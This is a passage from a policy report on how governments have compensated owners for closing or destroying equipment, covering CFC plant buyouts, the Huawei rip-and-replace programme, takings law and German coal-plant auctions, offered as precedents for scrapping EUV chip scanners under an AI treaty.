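For companies that made the chemicals, the members' list of eligible costs included the early retirement of a plant. Lost earnings were therefore eligible, whereas the chemical weapons treaty makes owners pay. Two other rules limited claims. The committee refused to pay for capacity installed after 25 July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a new plant and then offering to close it. It also reduced grants in proportion to any share of the plant that companies from industrialised countries owned.

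### Putting a price on the Indian and Chinese plants

The calculation for a chemical plant starts with a technical audit of its output, capacity, costs and prices. Estimators then project the profits the plant would have earned had it stayed open and discount them to today's money, as in the earlier example of the factory machine. Each step can be disputed, and the Indian talks lasted four years.

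India asked for $250 million, while the World Bank estimated that $179 million would be enough. At the final meeting in Beijing, donors would not go above $59 million even after India lowered its demand to $101 million. The two sides settled on $82 million, shared among four companies that made about 23,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. China had already accepted $150 million for about 50,000 tonnes. These figures come from Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000).

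One way to compare these sums is to ask how much profit per kilogram each would replace. The table assumes that output fell in equal steps to zero over ten years, that all the money arrived on India's timetable and that the discount rate was 10 percent. On those assumptions India's $82 million was worth about $57.5 million when the parties agreed it, because much of it came late. The plants gave up the equivalent of 66.8 million kilograms, discounted in the same way, so the settlement replaced a profit of

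$57.5 million ÷ 66.8 million kg ≈ $0.86 per kilogram.

| Proposal | Total ($ million) | Per tonne of yearly output | Profit replaced per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's first request | 250 | $10,900 | $2.63 |
| World Bank estimate for India | 179 | $7,800 | $1.88 |
| India's reduced request | 101 | $4,400 | $1.06 |
| Donors' limit | 59 | $2,600 | $0.62 |
| Indian settlement | 82 | $3,600 | $0.86 |
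| Chinese settlement | 150 | $3,000 | $0.72 |

Bulk CFCs probably sold for no more than a few dollars a kilogram at the time, so India's first request makes sense only if nearly all of the price was profit or if the request covered much besides profit. The settlement looks like a plausible margin for a basic chemical, but it was less than half of what the World Bank had thought necessary. The donors' reluctance to pay seems to have influenced the result more than the audit did.

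The calculation also stops in 2009, which is its most debatable feature. The treaty banned production in developing countries from 2010, so a strict donor could argue that nobody had lawful earnings to lose after that. But the parties also acknowledged in the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money, and India had waited until the Fund existed before joining. Whether earnings after the ban count as a loss depends on whether the ban would have existed without the payment. The same question would arise for any equipment that a treaty both bans and pays to destroy.

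Cutting supply also raises the price. A company that gives up half its output may earn more on the other half, as American producers did, and a careful payer would deduct this gain from the compensation. Perhaps for that reason, analysts quoted by Down To Earth thought India had done well out of the deal. India got about a fifth more per tonne than China.

### Quotas, audits and demolition

In its first projects in China, the World Bank paid individual companies to convert or close. World Bank (2014) describes this as slow and expensive, and it gave no control over national output because one factory could close with the Fund's money while another expanded to serve its customers. From 1997 the Bank and the Chinese government dealt with whole industries at a time. China accepted a ceiling on its total production for each year, which the government had to enforce on its companies.

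India accepted yearly ceilings too. According to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, a government statement said the money would compensate producers for meeting them. The treaty set the outer limits for both countries: a freeze in 1999, a 50 percent cut by 2005, an 85 percent cut by 2007 and a stop in 2010.

According to TEAP, the agreements with the seven countries that closed production under the Fund typically had these terms:

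- a schedule of yearly cuts, with a fixed sum for each year;
- independent technical audits, arranged by the agency in charge;
- yearly verification of output and of any dismantling;
- less money, or none, if the country missed its target or left equipment standing;
- no further claims on the Fund for the same closures.

India was to receive $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. The later payments gave the Fund something to withhold until the last plant had closed, whereas the United States had nothing left to withhold after it handed over the storehouse at Mayak. The Fund was less protected in the early years, because India would have received 41 percent of the money by the end of 2001, when steady cuts would have reduced its output by only about 20 percent. The owners' need for cash to develop other products could reasonably explain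 the large early payments, but a government that stopped cooperating in 2002 would have kept more money than it had earned.

In China, the programme awarded each year's money through bidding. Companies proposed how much they would cut and at what cost, and the programme chose those with the lowest cost per kilogram. The World Bank reports that China tied payments to performance and had the removal of old equipment verified and certified.

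For production lines, the agencies had to confirm that the owner had dismantled the reactor, the distillation towers, the tanks that received the finished product and the control equipment. The parts had to be, in TEAP's words, "rendered unusable for future ODS [ozone-depleting substance] production". Just switching off a line or selling the reactor to another chemical company would not have met that condition. The Fund was willing to give up the equipment's resale value to prevent a restart.

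On 1 July 2007, two and a half years ahead of schedule, China held a ceremony to mark the end of its CFC industry. Mongabay's *China to ban ozone-depleting CFCs* (2007) quotes the environment agency's order that, by 15 August, companies "must demolish equipment" for making CFCs. The World Bank reports that the last six plants closed that day, whereas UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative* reports that five of the six did. *Ozone layer issues*, from the IIR, an institute for the refrigeration industry, says the closures cut China's output from a 1998 peak of 55,000 tonnes to about 550. The remaining production was probably for an exempt use such as inhalers.

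China closed its CFC plants as part of a larger programme that ran from 1997 to 2013 and received $440 million from the Fund. The programme ended the production of more than 100,000 tons a year of several chemicals and paid for companies that used 110,000 tons a year to switch to substitutes. The $150 million for CFC producers was about a third of the total. Closing plants without helping their customers switch would have left a market for anyone who kept producing.

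### The Russian plants

The treaty treated Russia as an industrialised country, so Russia had to contribute to the Fund and could not draw on it. TEAP cites an estimate that Soviet industry could make 80,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the early 1980s. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and its plants kept producing CFCs during an economic collapse.

In 1998 ten donor governments set up a separate initiative, which the World Bank administered. They pledged roughly $20 million. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund already paying for ozone projects in former communist countries, also contributed. In return, seven Russian companies shut down their production of CFCs and related gases by the end of 2000.

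The $20 million works out to $250 per tonne of the Russian plants' old capacity, less than a tenth of what India received per tonne of output. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the Russian plants were running far below capacity. If they had been making 8,000 tonnes, a tenth of capacity, the payment would come to $2,500 a tonne. Russia was in a weaker position to ask for more because its deadline had already passed and its companies had no lawful earnings left to lose. Donors paid anyway because they wanted production to stop, and a country in breach with no money was unlikely to close the plants otherwise.

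### Production that came back

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 researchers used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

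Foam traps most of its CFC-11 and releases it slowly, so the amount produced must have been much larger than the amount in the air. TEAP's most likely scenario needed 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year. China made about that much of all CFCs combined in 1998, before the Fund paid it $150 million to close the industry.

The evidence points to new production elsewhere rather than at the dismantled lines, so it does not show that the Fund's money was wasted. TEAP considered 22 ways of making CFC-11 and thought two the most likely. These were tiny plants with minimal equipment and existing factories for HCFC-22, a refrigerant made in much the same way, although TEAP thought monitoring made the second unlikely in practice. Destroying particular reactors could not eliminate the knowledge of how to make a simple chemical, or the supply of its main ingredient, carbon tetrachloride,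 which other chemical plants unavoidably produce. A handful of tanks in a shed is enough to make low-grade CFC-11, but certainly not advanced chips.

Demand for CFC-11 had also continued. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, surveyed Chinese foam manufacturers, and its *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85 percent of them confirmed using the chemical. The next stage of the treaty may have contributed. In 2012 the Fund approved a grant to help Chinese foam makers give up HCFC-141b, which many had adopted in place of CFC-11. As HCFC-141b became scarcer, CFC-11 would have become more attractive, even though it was illegal.

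The Fund had no leverage over any of this because its instalments were due to end by 2010, before emissions began to rise, so it had nothing left to withhold when scientists reported the rise in 2018. Enforcement by the Chinese government, under international embarrassment, worked instead. EIA (2021) says that officials found 16 companies using CFC-11 illegally, sent teams to all 16 makers of carbon tetrachloride and installed real-time production monitors there. EIA had noted that these official findings were too small to explain the emissions. Even so, global emissions fell sharply between 2018 and 2019, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

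The source of some of the global increase remains unknown. The Ozone Secretariat describes a 2022 study by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that attributed 86 percent of the increase to Asia as a whole and found that western and tropical Asia probably contributed. Monitoring stations do not cover those regions well. A programme that pays for closure therefore needs a budget for inspections long after its final payment.

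### Paying plants to destroy their own waste

The worst payment scheme in this field came from a different treaty, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. Its Clean Development Mechanism let those countries meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that it kept out of the air.

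Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23. This gas has no large market, and many plants vented it. Under the rules at the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning it is cheap. The following example assumes a waste rate of 3 percent, a typical late-2000s credit price of €10, and a destruction cost of €0.20 per credit.

1 tonne of HCFC-22 → 30 kg of HFC-23 → 30 × 11.7 = 351 credits

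Credits: 351 × €10 = €3,510. Destruction: 351 × €0.20 ≈ €70.

The plant made a profit of about €3,440 by burning the HFC-23 waste from a tonne of HCFC-22, a refrigerant that probably sold for less than €2,000 a tonne. It would have been worth making HCFC-22 for the waste alone. In 2007 Michael Wara, a researcher at Stanford, estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits up to 2012, although destroying the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

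The officials who wrote the rules had foreseen part of the danger. Only plants that had operated in the early 2000s could earn credits, and only up to their past output and a waste rate of 3 percent. But an owner could still gain by running the plant up to the output limit, or by making no effort to reduce waste. Engineers can cut the waste to well below 3 percent by adjusting the process, but under the credit scheme doing so lost the owner money.

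The strongest evidence that owners responded to the credits came from the plants' own monitoring reports. From these, the researcher Lambert Schneider reported in 2011 that some plants made less waste in periods when they could not claim credits for it, and more when they could again. Several also kept production close to the level that earned the most credits. Owners denied manipulating anything, and waste rates do change for technical reasons. Such reasons do not easily explain the timing, but the timing does not show how much of the world's HCFC-22 production was due to the credits.

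All four companies that had shared India's $82 million also earned HFC-23 credits. The fund had paid them a fixed sum to make less CFC, but there was almost no limit on what they could then earn from HFC-23, a waste product of making HCFC-22. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, so the credits raised the profits of an industry that the Montreal Protocol was also meant to close.

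Three things limited the damage. China took 65 percent of the revenue from its plants' HFC-23 credits and put it into a public fund for climate work. In 2011 the board that ran the credit scheme lowered the maximum waste rate it would credit from 3 percent to 1 percent. This reduced the incentive but did not remove it, because at €10 a credit plants could still earn €1,170 per tonne of refrigerant for destroying waste at a cost of about €23. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market from 2013.

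When the credits stopped, plants lost the incentive to make extra HFC-23 waste, but also the incentive to burn it. EIA reported that some Chinese plants were venting HFC-23 even though destroying it was easy and cheap, and called for a formal promise to destroy all of it. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, and the Fund can now pay the incremental cost. Destruction is still hard to prove. Inside Climate News (2021) quoted experts who expected the Chinese plants to be hard to monitor, and in November 2026 the treaty's members were still discussing the gap between the amount of HFC-23 that countries report and the amount that scientists find in the air.

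The credits failed because each extra tonne earned the owner far more than it cost, and the owner controlled how many tonnes were produced. For the CFC closures, the fund paid a sum fixed in advance to destroy existing plants. Owners therefore had much less to gain by cheating while the agreement ran, although newcomers could still start up later.

### Closing the next generation of plants

In 2013 the Fund's committee promised China up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs by 2030. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports that this included money for retiring unused capacity. TEAP's work on CFC-11 shows why a payer might want to retire equipment that earns its owner nothing, because idle HCFC-22 lines were among the few places where a large illegal operation could have started quickly.

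China also had to ensure that plants receiving money did not switch to making HCFCs as an ingredient for other chemicals, which the treaty allows. Otherwise an owner could have collected the grant and kept the factory running. The first stage included $95 million for cutting production by 47,000 tons by 2015. That was about $2,000 a ton, about a third less than China had received for CFCs, before allowing for inflation.

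The Fund now also pays for cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the earlier chemicals and do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Members set the budget every three years after TEAP estimates the need. In October 2023 they agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026, which IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, called the largest replenishment so far.

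The next round went worse for the recipients. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that TEAP estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 percent of the estimate. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets.

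The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, and recent spending partly supports this. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) records that the committee approved $111.3 million in July 2026 for work in 93 countries. Two meetings a year at that rate would spend about $223 million, slightly less than the $232 million a year the new budget allows. But the budget would not cover the faster cuts in TEAP's estimate. If the Fund spends the money on schedule, contributors will also have no comparable reserve to draw on in 2029, and would have to nearly double their payments to keep the budget at the same level.

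## Huawei equipment in American networks: repaying private owners for removal and destruction

Of all the precedents, the removal of Chinese equipment from American telephone and internet networks comes closest to ordering a chipmaker to scrap a scanner. The ozone fund paid factories in other countries, whereas here the United States was dealing with companies under its own laws that owned working electronics their customers used every day.

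American officials feared that the Chinese government might gain access to the networks through equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. In 2020 Congress passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone and internet companies, to repay carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. The programme became known as "rip and replace".

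### Who had to remove equipment, and who could claim

The FCC tied the duty to remove the equipment to the Universal Service Fund, a subsidy that many carriers draw on to provide service in places where it would otherwise be too expensive. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), carriers that take this money may not spend it on buying, maintaining or improving anything from Huawei or ZTE, and must remove and replace what they already have. Under a draft of the order that imposed this duty, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, the repayment programme would start only if Congress provided the money.

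Carriers with 10 million customers or fewer could claim, but only for equipment they had obtained by 30 June 2020, the day the FCC formally named both manufacturers as security threats. This cut-off served the same purpose as the ozone fund's. If money ran short, carriers with up to 2 million customers had priority.

### Paying the price of a replacement

Each carrier first sent the FCC an estimate of its costs. It could use the prices in the FCC's *Final Catalog of Eligible Expenses and Estimated Costs* (2021), or submit its own figures with supporting documents and certify that it had made them in good faith. The carrier could claim no more than the approved total.

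The programme paid out against invoices. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) describes how FCC staff and Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that administers the fund, check each invoice against the price ranges in the catalogue. They also consider whether carriers typically incur such a cost when they switch, what the alternatives would have cost, and how the new equipment's functions compare with those of the old. By the end of May 2026 they had received 57,743 claims. The FCC reports that less than 0.1 percent of payments were improper, which is a good record for a programme of this size, although the FCC was assessing its own work.

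Carriers could upgrade their equipment if they paid the extra cost themselves. The law firm TLP explains that the programme covered only the price of a comparable replacement, and that the carrier had to provide a quote for the comparable model rather than rely on the catalogue. As a hypothetical example, if a comparable radio cost $80,000 and the carrier chose one for $110,000, the programme would pay $80,000 and the carrier $30,000.

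The FCC's published tests include no deduction for age, however, so a carrier could gain extra years of service for free, as Russia could when the United States replaced its reactors. Paying for a replacement also kept the network running, so the carrier lost few earnings and the programme did not have to estimate them. India and the ozone fund had argued for four years over such an estimate.

Repaying owners for the cost of replacements works only if someone sells a lawful substitute at a known price. Other manufacturers made radios that did the same job as Huawei's, but the owner of a banned EUV scanner would have nothing equivalent to buy. Even for DUV owners who could accept a cruder machine, a catalogue of replacement prices would be hard to compile because the few manufacturers negotiate privately.

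### Proving that the equipment was destroyed

A carrier had to make the old equipment permanently inoperable, and could not send it abroad in working order. The programme thus gave up any resale value, as the ozone fund did when it insisted on wrecked reactors. In the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021), officials recommended a different treatment for each of three kinds of equipment:

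- if it stored data, wipe the data, destroy the equipment and recycle the remains;
- if it processed data without storing any, destroy and recycle it;
- if it did neither, recycle it, once nobody could reconnect it to a network.

The FCC also advised carriers to use American disposal firms registered to handle military goods, because such firms already track what they receive and keep the scrap in the country. It encouraged carriers to keep inventories, shipping records and certificates of destruction. Carriers must keep their invoices and receipts for at least ten years after the last payment. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026), Ernst & Young visits every carrier to confirm the destruction, usually after the carrier has submitted all its claims.

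A few carriers have fallen short of the requirements. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for Stealth Communications, which had refused to let inspectors into two of its premises. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that another carrier could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment and agreed to pay $11,000. Such fines would not deter a large company. The FCC has a stronger sanction, which is to require a carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation to repay everything it received.

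Paperwork matters in this programme because a network contains many small boxes that look alike. An EUV scanner is the size of a bus, and the manufacturer knows where it delivered each one. Inspectors could watch every scanner being destroyed, so a programme to scrap them would need far fewer certificates.

### Forty cents on the dollar

In December 2020, Congress provided $1.9 billion, about 38 percent of the $4.98 billion in reasonable costs that the FCC approved in 2022. The FCC served the smaller carriers first and gave them 39.5 percent of their approved costs, and Level 3 Communications received nothing.

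| Date | Event | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Congress appropriates money | 1.90 |
| 2022 | FCC approves costs | 4.98 |
| December 2024 | Congress lets the FCC borrow the difference | 3.08 |
| May 2026 | Claims approved so far | 1.49 |
| June 2026 | FCC auctions radio frequencies | 3.57 |
| September 2026 | FCC announces that it has repaid the loan | 3.08 |

Because of the shortfall, a carrier that needed $10 million to replace its network could claim only $3.95 million and had to find the other $6.05 million. Its first withdrawal started a one-year deadline for removing all its Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC could extend the deadline for a carrier that was not at fault, but one that could not borrow the rest still had good reason to put off starting. In the meantime, equipment that the government considered a security threat stayed in service, and the carrier could not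 spend its federal subsidies on maintaining it.

Geoffrey Starks, then an FCC commissioner, said in *Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation* that "we couldn't finish the job" without full funding. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury in December 2024, four years after the first appropriation. The FCC raised funding for the smaller carriers to 100 percent of their original estimates and began paying in May 2025, with a new deadline of 8 May 2026. The remainder covered just under 30 percent of Level 3's costs.

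The work then sped up. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reports that carriers had completed 13 of the 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026. Most of the others have extensions. The effects of the money and the deadline are hard to separate, since both arrived together and most of the increase came in the last few months before the work was due.

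Carriers also faced obstacles other than money. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved less in claims than Congress had provided in 2020, partly because carriers claim after doing the work and most have until September 2026 or later to send in their invoices. But in the latest progress reports, about 35 percent of carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment, 15 percent were short of workers, 15 percent blamed the weather and 11 percent were waiting for permits or access to sites. Some also reported that prices had risen since they made their estimates, so an allocation of 100 percent of a 2022 estimate may no longer cover the whole cost. A carrier would then have to ask the FCC to change the allocation or pay the difference.

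The government recovered the loan by auctioning licences to use radio frequencies. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026) puts the winning bids at $3.572 billion. Taxpayers still bore the cost, since the government could have spent the auction money on something else, but earmarking the money made the programme easier for Congress to approve. Scanners have no obvious equivalent, unless a government sold the remaining rights to make advanced chips.

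For a treaty, the delay would matter more than the final cost. If a country ordered its fabs to scrap their scanners and then paid only 40 percent of the price, many scanners would probably still be running years later, and other members would suspect the country of cheating.

### Did the United States have to pay?

Congress chose to repay the carriers, though the Constitution may not have required it. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" for private property "taken for public use". The duty to remove the equipment came with a subsidy, so the government could have answered any takings claim by pointing out that a carrier could give up the subsidy and keep the equipment. A chipmaker ordered directly to scrap its scanners would not have that choice.

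Courts treat a taking of property more strictly than a limit on its use. If the government seizes a warehouse, it must normally pay, however good its reasons. If it restricts how the owner uses the warehouse, courts weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose under that test. The main exception is a rule that leaves land with no economic use, which courts treat as a taking.

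The government has an old defence against paying even for property it destroys outright. Its "police power", the general authority to protect health and safety, lets it get rid of dangerous or illegal goods without compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down red cedars that carried a disease to nearby apple orchards. The owners received $100 toward felling the trees and nothing for the trees themselves. Virginia paid the destruction cost but not the asset value, in the terms used for missiles and factory machines.

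How far this defence extends today is unsettled, and the best recent evidence comes from a gun accessory.

### The bump-stock cases

A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun by using the recoil to bounce the trigger against the shooter's finger. In October 2017 a man using rifles fitted with them killed 58 people in Las Vegas. Federal officials had told manufacturers in a series of letters since 2008 that many such devices were legal. In December 2018 the Justice Department announced that they were machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment.

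Bump stock owners sued, and at first they lost. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2019), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims rejected one claim because the government had used its police power. The Federal Circuit upheld the result two years later for a different reason. The majority reasoned that the 1986 ban was older than the devices, so anyone who bought a bump stock owned it subject to that ban and had never had a right to keep it that the government could take.

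The judges deliberately left the police-power question open and explained why it is hard. The Supreme Court has described "public use" as covering everything the police power covers, so if using the police power meant the government didn't have to pay, the Takings Clause would apply to very little. One judge would have decided the question, ruling that the police power covers dangerous and unusual weapons.

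In June 2024 the Supreme Court decided in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule. This meant the owners' title had not been limited after all, and two courts have since let claims go ahead. In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Lane v. United States*, allowed a claim by a man who had owned three bump stocks. The government had already dropped its police-power argument, so the ruling did little to settle how strong that argument is.

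The larger case concerns Slide Fire, the company that invented the modern bump stock. It destroyed more than 85,000 of them and says they were worth $350 to $1,200 each, which would make the whole stock worth between about $30 million and $102 million. On 5 June 2026 Judge Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, ruled on what the company could claim:

| Slide Fire's claim | Ruling |
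|---|---|
| Value of the bump stocks, as property taken | May proceed |
| Cost of destroying them | May proceed |
| Patents and other intellectual property made useless | May proceed |
| Revenue lost because of the ban | Not compensable |

The government argued that it had not taken anything, because the owners had destroyed the devices themselves. Smith rejected this, as the court had in an earlier ruling in the same case. The claim for the cost of destruction survives on the narrower ground that the rule was unlawful, officials had told the company to destroy the devices, and every dollar the company spent saved the government a dollar. An owner who obeyed a valid law could not use that argument.

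The ruling on patents is the most open to challenge. The government pointed out that the rule had not cancelled the patents, and Slide Fire could still have stopped others from copying its design. Smith held that a patent nobody may lawfully use has in effect been taken.

These rulings decide only that the owners have described a valid claim. They do not order the government to pay anyone, and both sides still have to gather evidence on what the property was worth. Owners who destroyed their bump stocks in March 2019 were still waiting for money more than seven years later. The government has meanwhile conceded the main point of law, and PolicyRisk's *Supreme Court Forces ATF to Un-Machine-Gun the Bump Stock Ban* (2026) reports that the government formally removed the devices from its definition of a machine gun in May 2026.

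### What an American fab could claim

A fab ordered to scrap its scanners would have a stronger claim to payment than the bump-stock owners did. No existing law bans owning a scanner, so the reasoning that defeated the owners in 2021 would not apply. The order would also require destruction, which at least two trial courts have treated as a possible taking of the property itself. The government's best remaining argument would be the police power, and it could say that advanced AI threatens far more people than diseased cedars or fast-firing rifles do. However, scanners also print chips for phones and hospital equipment, and the government has spent heavily to bring them into the country. A court would probably require payment, but the Federal Circuit has not addressed the point.

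Just compensation would be less than the fab's loss, because it is normally the market value of the property on the day the government takes it. Smith cites two Supreme Court cases in which owners asked for more. In one, the army took a family's land for a weapons-testing ground and paid nothing for the corn-canning business this destroyed. In the other, General Motors could not recover lost profits after the government took over its warehouse.

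A buyer who expected the invented factory machine to bring in future earnings worth $15.2 million would pay up to that amount for it. The market value could therefore include much of the lost earnings if the court ignored the treaty when valuing the machine. American courts usually ignore how the government project that causes a taking affects prices, but a worldwide ban on scanners would be an unusual project. Even if a court ignored the treaty, it might not compensate the owner for the fab's other tools, which would stand idle without the scanner. Companies that service the scanner or buy the chips would almost certainly get nothing, because the order would not target their property.

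The government could reduce what it owes by leaving the scanner in place and forbidding its use for AI chips, which courts would judge under the more lenient test for restrictions on use. It could also exempt existing machines, as Congress did with machine guns in 1986. Smith writes that Congress did so partly to avoid a large compensation bill. Both options would leave working scanners behind, which scrapping is meant to prevent.

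Under the Federal Circuit's reasoning, a third option is for Congress to pass a law now allowing the government to order the destruction, without payment, of any EUV scanner installed after a certain date. Later buyers would then own their machines subject to that law. The law would have to be specific, since the court distinguished the 1986 ban, which describes how a weapon works, from a broad grant of power to regulate. The law would also set the cut-off date that any compensation scheme needs. Chipmakers would respond by building elsewhere or demanding larger subsidies, in which case the government might pay in advance for a loss that never happens.

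Lawsuits would be a poor way to finance a treaty. A chipmaker could go bankrupt while waiting seven years for several hundred million dollars per machine, and it would fight the order in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by setting a price in the law and providing all the money before the deadline, which it failed to do for the carriers. The Takings Clause would then mainly set a minimum for the negotiated price, because a chipmaker offered 40 percent of what it was owed could sue for the rest.

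That floor would protect TSMC's plant in Arizona as well as American-owned fabs. It would not protect a fab in Taiwan or South Korea that closed because its own government had signed the treaty, even if the United States had pressed for the closure. The fab's owner would have to rely on its own country's law or on investment treaties. Some European coal companies have used such treaties to seek payment for plants they had to close.

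## Coal plants in Germany and the Netherlands: auctions, negotiated payments and none

Germany and the Netherlands both passed laws around 2020 to stop power stations burning coal. Some of the plants had been open for only about five years, and three companies, RWE, Uniper and Vattenfall, owned plants in both countries. Germany paid owners, setting the amounts by auction for one kind of coal and by negotiation for the other. The Netherlands gave most owners several years' notice and no money.

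### Auctions for hard coal

Germany's law of July 2020 set 2038 as the last possible year for coal power. Frontier Economics' *Result of the first German coal phase-out auction are in* explains that the law fixed the payments for lignite (soft brown coal) plants, while owners of hard coal plants had to compete for theirs.

Owners of German hard coal plants competed in reverse auctions, in which sellers bid and the lowest price wins. The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, announced how much capacity it wanted to retire, and each owner submitted a sealed bid for the payment per megawatt it would accept to stop burning coal. Winners received what they had bid. The law capped the bids and lowered the cap over time. After the last auction, the regulator would order the remaining plants to stop, oldest first, without payment.

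The regulator ranked bids by dividing the price per megawatt by the plant's average past emissions of carbon dioxide per megawatt, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Suppose plant A bids €90,000 per megawatt and has emitted 4,500 tonnes a year per megawatt, while plant B bids €60,000 and has emitted 2,000 tonnes. A costs €20 for each tonne of yearly emissions and B costs €30, so A wins. This method favoured plants that ran a lot, and because it used past emissions, owners could not improve their ranking by burning more coal once the scheme had started. A scheme to reduce chip output could similarly divide the bid for each scanner by the number of wafers it had printed.

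| Results announced | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity awarded (MW) | Highest bid allowed (€ per MW) | Price paid (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 165,000 | 66,259 on average |
| April 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 155,000 | 0 to 59,000 |
| July 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 155,000 | 102,799 on average |
| August 2023 (last) | 542 | about 280 | 89,000 | 45,000 to 85,200 |

Germany's first auction cost €317 million. The largest winners were Vattenfall's two units at Moorburg in Hamburg, Uniper's Heyden, and RWE's Ibbenbüren and Westfalen E, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*. Moorburg had opened in 2015, and S&P Global (2020) counted 2.4 gigawatts of modern units among the winners, half of the capacity awarded.

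Their owners accepted a small fraction of what such plants cost to build. Uniper's MPP3 plant in Rotterdam, which opened at about the same time, cost about €1.6 billion, or roughly €1.5 million per megawatt, and the average winner in the first auction received about 4 percent of that. The lowest price an owner will accept depends on what the plant would still earn, not on what the owner has already spent. Rising carbon prices and cheap wind and solar power had made those future earnings small, so the plants were cheap to buy out. Their future earnings were worth less than their book value, whereas those of the invented factory machine were worth three times its book value.

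The threat of unpaid closure also lowered the bids. Suppose a plant would make profits worth €100,000 per megawatt by running until 2038, but only €60,000 by running until 2027, when its owner expects to be ordered to close without payment. The owner then gains from any payment above €60,000, so the threat saves the government up to €40,000 per megawatt. Hanns Koenig of the energy consultancy Aurora Energy Research told RenewEconomy that the success of newer plants might leave some older ones without a chance in later auctions, so that they closed without payment.

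The auctions worked less well when few owners took part. The July 2021 round attracted fewer megawatts than the regulator wanted, so every bidder won, even those who had bid the maximum, and the average price was 55 percent higher than in the first round. An owner who expects every bid to succeed has no reason to ask for less than the cap. The last round attracted about half the capacity sought, all of it from small plants. Klaus Müller, the regulator's president, announced in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) that the oldest remaining plants would now have to stop, and that their operators "will no longer be financially compensated". The cap and the closure orders limited the cost even when there were few bidders.

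Germany paid these owners to stop burning coal but did not require them to demolish anything. When Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the government let several plants that had won payments, including Heyden, return to the market for a time, which was useful in the energy crisis. A treaty meant to last would need the proof of destruction that the ozone fund demanded, and owners would probably ask for more money if they could not keep the plant in case it became useful again.

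### Negotiated payments for lignite

Most of Germany's lignite plants belonged to RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the east, so an auction would have had little competition. The government negotiated instead, and agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. EUV scanners also have only a handful of owners, so an auction for them would be difficult too.

These payments needed the European Commission's approval, because EU law forbids member states to give companies "state aid", meaning subsidies that could distort competition, without it. State-aid rules limit how much a government can pay, since the Commission will not normally approve more than is needed to compensate the owner for its losses, whereas the US Takings Clause sets a minimum.

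The Commission opened an in-depth investigation with its decision *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021). To calculate lost profit, Germany had to compare a forecast in which the plants closed on the agreed dates with one in which they ran for as long as they were profitable. The loss was the difference in profit, discounted to present value. The Commission doubted that Germany should compensate profits so far in the future, and questioned the fuel and carbon prices behind the estimates.

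Such forecasts are very sensitive to their assumptions, as an invented example shows. Suppose electricity sells for €60 per megawatt-hour, fuel and running costs are €15, and the plant emits 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Then

profit at a carbon price of €30 = 60 − 15 − (1.1 × 30) = €12
profit at a carbon price of €45 = 60 − 15 − (1.1 × 45) = −€4.50

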